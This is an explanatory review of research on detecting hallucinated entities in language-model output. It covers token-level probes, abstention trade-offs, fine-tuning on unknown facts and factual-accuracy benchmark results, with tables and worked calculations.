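A long answer may contain dozens of names and dates, some right and some wrong, so a single score for the whole answer is not much use. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes that score every token as the model produces it. They gave each entity (a name, date, place or citation) the highest score of any of its tokens, which makes sense because only part of an entity may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002".

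The team had models write long answers about scientific topics, famous people, court cases and academic references. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for evidence, and labelled each entity "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The team counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinations. Labelling was the expensive part of the work, at about $0.70 per answer.

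A human checker agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. In a separate test, the team planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. Claude found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. Counting "insufficient information" as a hallucination probably increases these false flags for obscure subjects. If a true detail is hard to find online, the probe learns to treat it as an error, so it may partly detect how obscure a detail is rather than whether it is false.

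The simpler probe is linear and leaves the model unchanged. The other also trains LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights inserted into the model's layers. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Test | Linear probe | Probe with adapters | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on general topics | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Long medical answers | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| TriviaQA | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
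| Mathematics problems | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

The probes were not trained on the medical or mathematics questions. The TriviaQA scores are inflated because the team kept only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities did better on those questions (0.94) than the linear probe (0.92). The probes' advantage is clearest in long answers.

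Asking the model directly works badly for long answers. When Obeso and colleagues asked the two Llama models whether a sentence the models had just written contained a hallucination, the AUROC was only 0.58–0.68 for long answers, compared with 0.81–0.89 for trivia.

The best probe catches 72% of the hallucinated entities in long answers on general topics, at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones. In an answer with 50 entities, 10 of them wrong, it would flag about seven of the wrong entities and four of the correct ones. The reader would have to check all 11, and three errors would go unflagged.

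Adapters can also damage the model they are meant to monitor. In Llama 3.1 8B, adapters trained only for detection cut the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 71% to 63%. Penalising changes to the model's output during training prevented nearly all of this loss, keeping the score at 71%, and lowered the detection AUROC by less than 0.01.

Probes trained on long answers worked nearly as well on trivia as probes trained on trivia, scoring less than 0.05 lower. But probes trained on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long answers. Most research on detecting errors uses short questions, so its scores may not carry over to the way people use chatbots.

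Probes also worked on text from other models. Obeso and colleagues had one model read another's answers and applied the reader's probe, which usually lowered the AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04. The probe had no access to the writer's activations, so in this test it can't have been detecting the writer's uncertainty. It may instead respond to names the reader doesn't recognise, or to wording that often accompanies invented details. The first explanation fits their finding that text from larger models was harder to check, perhaps because it contained true facts that a smaller reader had never learned.

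Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that many errors falsely connect real things and contain no invented name. They asked Claude whether each entity was correct in its context, so "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace should count as an error. But they do not report separate scores for invented names and misplaced real ones. The misplaced ones are probably harder to detect, since the probes Cheang and colleagues tested did much worse on errors about familiar subjects.

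### What a threshold costs

Whether a detector is worth using depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-c$. If the probability of being right is $p$, the expected value of answering is

$$p - c(1-p)$$

Answering has a positive expected value only if $p > c/(1+c)$, where $p$ is the probability that the answer is right and $c$ is the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a correct one. If the harm and benefit are equal ($c = 1$), the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If $c = 9$, it should answer only when it has more than a 90% chance of being right.

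Bhatnagar and colleagues measured how Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on TriviaQA rose as their question-only detector rejected more questions. The table converts their percentages into counts for 1,000 questions. The last column shows how many correct answers are lost for each additional error avoided, compared with the row above.

| Questions answered | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Correct answers lost per error avoided |
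|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 857 | 143 | – |
| 800 | 733 | 67 | 1.6 |
| 600 | 574 | 26 | 3.9 |
| 400 | 391 | 9 | 10.6 |

Rejecting the first 200 questions is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than 1.6 times as much harm as a correct one does good. Going from 600 answers to 400 is worthwhile only if it does more than ten times as much. The exact counts are doubtful, because the paper elsewhere gives the same model's accuracy on TriviaQA as 56.7%, not 85.7%. If the lower figure is right, the model makes more errors, and the detector would prevent more of them for each correct answer lost. But the number of correct answers lost per error prevented should still rise with each step, since the detector starts with the questions it rates most likely to be answered wrongly.

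The trade-off is different if the model looks up the rejected questions instead of abstaining. If it answers 600 questions directly and searches for the other 400, the searches cover 117 of the 143 questions it would have got wrong, and the other 283 searches are unnecessary. That seems worthwhile for most purposes, provided the search finds the right answer and the model uses it.

Obeso and colleagues used SimpleQA to test abstention while the model was writing its answer. The system stopped the model and replaced its answer with an abstention as soon as any token scored above 0.5. These are the results for 1,000 questions, again calculated from their percentages.

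| Model | Correct, no detector | Correct, with detector | Wrong, no detector | Wrong, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 212 | 96 | 549 | 95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 11 | 81 | 11 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 55 | 29 | 240 | 47 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 21 | 544 | 71 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44 | 13 | 750 | 99 |

The detector removed 80–87% of the wrong answers and 46–71% of the correct ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, it avoided about four errors for each correct answer lost, which looks far better than the ratios for Qwen on TriviaQA. Much of the difference arises because Llama was wrong on 72% of the SimpleQA questions it attempted, so most of the answers flagged by even a poor detector would have been wrong.

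With $c = 1$, Llama's total rises from −337 points to about zero, but a model that declined every question would also score zero. Obeso and colleagues call the loss of about half the correct answers impractical for ordinary use.

### One detector for training data and errors?

Developers who want to detect both training data and factual errors need more than one score, because a text can be true or false whether or not the model was trained on it. For example, a false rumour in an old newspaper article may be in the training data, while a true report published yesterday is not. Ranking texts by membership would then put the rumour above the report, which is the wrong order for accuracy. The two tasks might still use some of the same information inside the model, but that would have to be tested directly.

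*Beyond Next Token Probabilities* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca et al., 2026) applied one detector design, LOS-Net, to both tasks. LOS-Net uses the model's output probabilities, not its activations. At each token, it takes the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities and the probability and rank of the token that actually came next. A transformer with about a million parameters turns this sequence into a score.

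LOS-Net, which reads a model's output probabilities, detected wrong answers from Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with an AUROC of 0.72–0.77 on two sets of factual questions. Probes that read activations did only slightly better, at 0.72–0.78. LOS-Net also scored 0.89–0.96 on BookMIA, which tests whether a detector can tell if a book excerpt was in a model's training data. Bar-Shalom and colleagues kept all excerpts from a book on the same side of the split between the detector's training and test data, so the detector could not succeed by recognising a book it had already seen. But the non-member books were all released after 2023, so the detector may still rely on dates.

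Bar-Shalom and colleagues show that one technique suits both membership detection and error detection, but not that the two tasks share a signal. They trained a separate detector for each task, on separate data. The membership detector used the model's probabilities for a given text, while the error detector used the model's probabilities for its own answer. The researchers did not test whether a detector trained for one task could do the other.

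In a 2026 workshop paper, *Analyse des signaux de mémorisation dans les modèles de langage*, Semmar and SanJuan looked for signs of memorisation in activations by combining two measures: how far an MLP layer moves the residual stream, and how closely that movement agrees with the one made by attention. They hypothesised that strong internal signals behind a confident, correct answer might indicate that the training data contained similar text.

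On 50 questions about COVID-19, the measures' AUROC for predicting whether answers were correct was 0.67 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.60 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.58 for Ministral 3B. With 50 questions, the standard error is about 0.08, so the two lower scores are hard to distinguish from guessing. The experiment can't link the measures to training-data membership because it had no labels for which texts were in the training data.

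Semmar and SanJuan also point to one answer that closely resembles a passage in a scientific review, though they note that its content is standard knowledge. The review appeared in 2025, after Meta had released both Llama models, so unless Ministral wrote the answer, the resemblance must come from other texts or from chance.

### Training on facts the model does not know

Developers can train the model itself to abstain instead of using a separate detector. The training examples must match what that model knows, because teaching it to state facts it hasn't learned can make it hallucinate more. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in Google's PaLM 2-S.

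They first asked the model each question 170 times, using ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly, which happened for 36% of the facts. They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes over the data, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. At that point, leaving the unknown facts out of training made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had learned all the facts, and training on the unknown ones had clearly lowered its accuracy on new questions.

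A simple formula fitted the results well ($R^2 = 0.86$):

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model has learned, and $u$ is the share made up of unknown facts it has learned. If half the set is known and half unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half, and 36.4% when it has learned both halves.

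Training only on unknown facts hurt accuracy most. On questions that the original model had answered correctly with every set of examples, accuracy was 95.6% if training stopped early but fell to 55.8% after 50 passes. Long training alone did not cause the drop, because accuracy barely fell when the training set contained only known facts.

Gekhman and colleagues interpret the fall in accuracy as a greater tendency to hallucinate. But they measured accuracy on questions the model had to answer, which can't distinguish a learned habit of inventing answers from a loss of recall. Both give users wrong answers, though they may need different remedies.

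Later work supports the idea that the model loses recall of facts it had already learned. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, taught Qwen2.5-1.5B invented biographies by continuing its pretraining, then fine-tuned it on questions about them. When they replaced all the fine-tuning questions about one kind of detail, such as university subjects, with questions about people the model had never seen, its accuracy on that kind of detail fell by more than half for people whose biographies it had already learned. Accuracy on other details and on real-world questions also fell, but by less.

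The mix of known and unknown facts mattered more than the number of unknown ones. A few unknown facts did little harm if the model was also trained on known facts of the same kind, but if every example of that kind was unknown, even a small number caused severe errors.

Dang and colleagues traced this to attention. After training on unknown facts, the model attended less to the person's name when it began to produce the detail, and weaker attention went with more errors. Recall depends on this attention, and it makes sense that training would weaken it, because attending to a name doesn't help when the model has stored nothing about that person. Adding a small number of known facts near the end of training restored much of the attention and reduced the errors. Because the intervention changed attention and errors together, it supports the explanation but doesn't fully prove it.

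Cheang and colleagues found that training may not teach a model to decline questions about familiar subjects that it would get wrong, even when the training examples match what the model knows.

### How often do current models answer wrongly instead of abstaining?

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tests models on hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and engineering. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining doesn't lower it. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

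In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and gave partial answers or none to the other 9%. So even the most knowledgeable model gave wrong answers to about 57% of the questions it didn't get right (12/21).

This is still much better than a few months earlier. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 57%, with a net score of 20. That implies it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly and had a hallucination rate of about 86%. The newer version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores. Accuracy has therefore probably improved more than these figures show.

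Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, since a small model called LFM3-1.7B came next with 8%, and a model that never answered would score 0%. The test measures only what models write, so it doesn't show whether Gemini abstains because of an internal sign of missing knowledge or because of a general tendency not to answer difficult questions.

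That caution probably reduces the number of correct answers. Versions of Claude Fable 5.2 took the top three net scores, the lowest of which was 64, so a Gemini 4 model with a hallucination rate of 4% can have answered at most about 65% of the questions correctly. At 65%, it would give 14 fewer correct answers than Claude per 100 questions and about 11 fewer wrong ones. It would then be the better choice if a wrong answer did more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a correct one did good. If its accuracy were only 50%, the harm would have to be about three times the good.
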